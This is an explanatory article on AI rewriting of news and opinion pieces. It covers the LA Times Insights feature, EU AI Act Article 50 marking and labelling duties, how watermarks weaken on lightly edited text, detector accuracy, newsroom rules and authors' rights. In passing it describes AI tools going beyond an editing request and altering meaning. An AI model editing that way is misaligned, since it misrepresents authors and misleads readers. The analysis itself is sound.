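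Law360's tool works on a draft, so a reporter who knows the case can catch a bad suggestion before publication, and readers see only the finished article. In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times instead left its columnists' words alone and added AI-written material that readers could see. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, announced the feature, called Insights. Deseret News (2025) reported that the technology companies Particle and Perplexity helped develop it.

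Readers who click the Insights button on a Los Angeles Times opinion piece see a political label such as "center left", a summary of the argument, and other views on the subject. The paper tells readers that AI, not its editorial staff, creates this material. Critics objected to the lack of editorial oversight.

Gustavo Arellano argued in a column that Anaheim, California, should remember the Ku Klux Klan's part in its history. Insights added a note saying that local accounts occasionally present the Klan of the 1920s as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reported that the newspaper removed Insights from the column a day after the feature launched. UTS (2025), a comment from the University of Technology Sydney, credits a New York Times journalist with drawing attention to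 the note.

The note may well have been accurate. It ended by saying that such accounts were "minimizing" the Klan's "ideological threat". If that was meant as criticism of the accounts, it supported Arellano's point that the city had forgotten its past. But Insights presented it as a different view, so readers naturally took it as an argument against the column. A feature that adds opposing views to opinion pieces will sometimes have to look for arguments against claims that hardly anyone disputes.

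Soon-Shiong had also wanted an AI "bias meter", but the paper never launched it. About a month after the Klan note, managing editor Hector Becerra told a meeting that the paper had "moved on" from the idea, according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. "I can't say that anyone was a huge fan of it," Becerra said.

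## What rules and safeguards apply to machine rewriting?

Law360's managers set their own rules for how reporters should use a bias checker, and the Los Angeles Times dropped its bias meter without a regulator asking it to. Publishers and software companies in the European Union now have less freedom. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required a hidden mark on some machine-edited text and a visible label on some. Both requirements have exceptions for editing, and much news rewriting is a borderline case.

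### Which edits need a hidden mark?

Providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market, must make sure that software can recognise the system's output as generated or altered by AI. This marking duty doesn't apply if the system only helps with "standard editing" or doesn't "substantially alter the input data provided by the deployer or the semantics thereof". A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally, such as a newspaper.

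The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how officials read these exceptions, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. Standard editing covers small improvements to grammar, readability and format. An edit goes further if it materially changes the text's "meaning, style or intent". A material change to any one of these is enough, and a tool that makes an article sound more conservative changes its style even if it keeps every fact. A provider could argue from one of the Commission's examples, which describes rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning", that all three must change, but the general definition seems the better guide.

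The Commission counts AI translation, but not AI summarization, as a minor alteration that needs no mark. Translation changes every word, so the Commission can't be deciding by the number of words changed.

Suppose a tool edits the sentence "An audit revealed that money was missing", changing one word in each version below. The last column gives the predicted result of applying the Commission's test.

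| New verb | Effect on the claim | Does the output need a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| "showed" | The newspaper still presents the loss as a fact | No |
| "said" | The newspaper no longer vouches for the loss | Arguable |
| "alleged" | The newspaper hints that the audit may be wrong | Probably |

Changing "revealed" to "alleged" alters the meaning without correcting any grammar, so it isn't standard editing. The provider's better defence is the second exception, since the Commission considers an alteration substantial only if the system has changed the text or its meaning "significantly". Changing one verb in an 800-word article could still be significant if the story is about the missing money, because the newspaper would then be reporting an accusation instead of a loss.

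A tool's design can also affect whether its output must be marked. The European Commission excludes very short outputs, such as single words, from the marking duty. Output from a tool that only suggests "alleged" beside the text therefore needs no mark, while a whole edited article returned by a tool may need one.

### Why a watermark would miss the edit

Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, to show that they comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Signatories promise to add digitally signed metadata and a watermark hidden in the text to Word, PDF and HTML files, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Plain text gets only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (words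 or pieces of words) gets neither. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) gives that threshold as about 150 words and also reports that Anthropic plans to watermark text from future Claude models.

A text watermark works by slightly influencing the model's choice of words. In one well-known design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model favours one group. A detector counts the favoured words, g, among all T words and computes

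$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

Human text has a z-score of around 0, and a cautious threshold for detecting a watermark might be 4. Suppose the model picks a favoured word 90% of the time when it has a free choice. If it writes 500 words, about 450 are favoured and z is about 18. If it changes eight words of a 500-word article and copies the rest, about 253 are favoured and z is only 0.3. The model would have to choose about 112 of the 500 words to reach 4. Any watermark based on word choice is weak when the model has chosen few of the words. Metadata doesn't have this problem, but it is lost when somebody copies the text out of the file.

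Providers of systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is whichever is lower.

### When must readers see a label?

The second duty requires deployers to tell readers when AI has generated or altered a published text that is meant to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The category is broad. The European Commission's examples include an AI summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision. A machine-neutralised report on the Harbour Street shelter would also need a label, unless it met the exception for reviewed text. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it doesn't count as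 published.

No label is needed if a qualified person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised real control over it, and somebody is legally responsible for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if software rewords the article after the editor has signed it off.

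Google's rewritten headlines are a harder case because a company that only passes on other people's text isn't a deployer. But Google's software alters the headlines, so it seems Google would have to label those about public affairs if it showed them to readers in the EU. For very short texts, the Code allows a notice elsewhere on the screen.

Signatories label an altered article with an "AI MODIFIED" icon or an equivalent, for example near the headline. Readers can then see that a machine changed the text, but not whether it shortened a paragraph or removed the word "lifeline". The Orrick guide mentions plans for an interactive version with information about a text's origin, which would be more useful if it also listed the edits.

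The exception for reviewed text is reasonable, since a named publisher is responsible for any errors. But it lets a newspaper run a columnist's article through a rewriting tool, have an editor check it and publish it without a label. Article 50 doesn't require the columnist's consent. The labelling duty also covers foreign deployers who aim text at EU readers, but networks such as CopyCop that invent journalists are unlikely to label their articles honestly.

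### Can software recognise a neutralised text?

If nobody has marked or labelled a rewrite, an editor may use software that looks for signs of machine writing. Two benchmarks, *WETBench* from 2025 and its 2026 successor by Quaremba and colleagues, include Wikipedia text that a model only neutralised. The table shows average accuracy on English text, where guessing would score 50%.

| What the model did | Trained detectors, 2025 | Trained detectors, 2026 | Detectors without training, 2026 |
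|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralised a sentence | 61% | 64.0% | 51.5–57.1% |
| Neutralised a paragraph | 77% | 79.7% | 56.4–61.6% |
| Summarised an article | 90% | 90.9% | 57.6–64.7% |

A neutralised sentence is hard to recognise as machine-edited because most of its words may still be the human author's. The trained detectors had learned from examples of the same task by the same models, an advantage an editor wouldn't have. Quaremba and colleagues also tried four ready-made detectors, which were more than 93% accurate on articles that a model had written from a one-line prompt, but only 47–73% accurate on the editing tasks. The rewrites came from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so the figures for current models may differ.

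A detector with 64% accuracy would be of little practical use. Suppose a model made 100 of 1,000 edits and the detector is right 64% of the time about both machine and human edits. It would flag 64 machine edits and 324 human ones, so about five out of six flagged edits would be human. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine had worked on the text, not whether it had changed "revealed" to "alleged". False-news detectors are also sensitive to wording. In the tests for *MANTIS* (2026), every existing detector was vulnerable to at least one kind of restyling meant to keep an article's main claim.

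### Wikipedia and newsroom rules

Wikipedia's volunteers can't rely on detectors, so in March 2026 the English edition banned the use of LLMs to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them for some translation and to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. They have to check each suggestion, and the model may not add content. Asking an LLM to neutralise another editor's paragraph therefore breaks the rule, even if the result is good. According to the rule, a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning until the cited sources no longer support the text.

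News organisations tend to restrict the role of AI instead of banning it:

- The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material, and not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content.
- The New York Times allowed staff to use AI for suggested edits and headlines in early 2025, but told them not to draft or significantly revise an article with it.
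- The BBC began a trial in June 2025 in which a model rewrote stories from a local reporting service in the BBC's house style. A BBC journalist checked each one before publication.

Newsrooms often revise such rules, so some details may have changed. The BBC trial is the closest to the rewriting that Article 50 covers, and it rightly had a person check the text after the model's last change.

### What can the author of a signed column do?

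An author's legal right to object to a rewrite depends on the country and the contract. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. British law excludes articles written for newspapers and magazines from this right, so the right rarely helps columnists there. Authors in France and Germany have stronger protection.

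American law gives writers no general right of this kind. Freelancers who have kept their copyright can argue that they licensed only the text they submitted, not a rewritten version. The comedy group Monty Python won a similar argument in 1976, after the broadcaster ABC cut its programmes heavily without permission. Staff columnists usually can't make this argument, because their employer owns the copyright. But many American newsroom unions have negotiated the right to withhold a byline, so writers can keep their names off altered articles.

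Writers can best protect themselves before publication. A freelancer can ask for a contract clause that requires their approval for any change to the meaning, including changes made with software. Writers should also keep their submitted draft. If a tool has changed "errors" to "fraud", the draft shows that the writer did not make the accusation, and the writer can demand a correction or the removal of their name.

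### What do practical safeguards cost?

Most publishers will need something quicker than a legal dispute. For example, software might change 15 of the 40 sentences in an 800-word column. The times below are rough assumptions, because the studies measured people's judgements and not how long editors took.

**Showing every change** saves the editor from searching for changes and often missing the important word. At 30 seconds per changed sentence, the review takes about eight minutes. Heavier edits, like GPT-4's on Wikipedia sentences, take longer to review, so a publisher can save time by choosing a tool that edits less. Highlighting doesn't settle whether a change is acceptable, since Morris and colleagues' raters often disagreed about highlighted changes.

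**Limiting the tool to suggestions** takes about as long as reviewing edits it has already applied, but is safer when time runs out because the unreviewed sentences keep the author's wording. Suggestions can still influence a writer, as the experiment with a deliberately biased assistant showed, though that assistant supplied new opinions rather than small corrections.

**Linking to the original** takes almost no work once the publisher has set it up. It probably won't protect most readers, since one-sided search summaries swayed people even when the full results were on the same page. The link mainly helps critics, researchers and the author, who have a reason to compare the versions.

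**Listing the claims before and after** is most useful for summaries and heavy rewrites, where highlighting the changes would mark almost every word. Suppose the column's rewrite contains 80 claims and the software has altered four. With the error rates of the single-model checkers described earlier, the editor would get about 11 warnings, three of them correct, and would miss one altered claim. At a minute per warning, the review would take 11 minutes, and checking for lost claims as well could double that. For a column with 15 small edits, reading the highlighted changes is quicker and more reliable.

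**Asking the author to sign off** adds a check by the person who knows what the column was meant to argue. But authors miss problems too, and many of the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues approved text that exaggerated their views. Showing authors only the changed words might help. The author may need just five minutes, but the editor could wait hours for a reply. That delay is a problem for breaking news, but much less so for a weekly column.

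For signed opinion pieces, it is worth the delay to have the machine suggest changes and the author approve them. For a news report, an editor with access to the reporter's notes can approve the changes instead.

### Should readers be able to choose a neutral version?

There is a good case for letting readers neutralise what they read. A conservative who would skip a hostile headline may read a calmer one, and the reframed MSNBC headlines raised conservatives' trust slightly without lowering liberals' trust. The original remains available, and nobody else has to read the new version. Few people think readers need an author's permission to translate an article with software, and a private change of tone seems no worse.

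The choice is fair only if readers know what they are getting. Readers who ask for a different tone may also get different claims, as with some of the reframed headlines. Someone who always reads neutralised columns could also underestimate how strongly other people feel. A tool can reduce both problems by showing its changes and presenting the result as a machine's version of the column.

When a publisher alters a signed column for everyone, however, readers still take the signature to mean that the columnist stands behind the words. If software changes "lifeline" to "funding", the columnist seems to hold a milder view and has to answer to readers for a change the software made.

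Authors who submit an article accept some editing, but agreeing to cuts and corrections isn't the same as agreeing to a different opinion. Publishers can object that human editors have always changed copy, often without asking about every word. With human editors, though, authors can usually find out who made a change and argue about it. A tool the author once accepted can also begin to make different edits, because the software company can update its model overnight.

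Requiring consent shouldn't give authors a veto over corrections. A publisher must be able to remove a libel or a false figure, and it has no duty to print a column it dislikes. It can do both without putting its own opinion under somebody else's name. If the columnist won't agree to remove the word "lifeline", the newspaper can print it, reject the column or add a note about the shelter's other sources of income.
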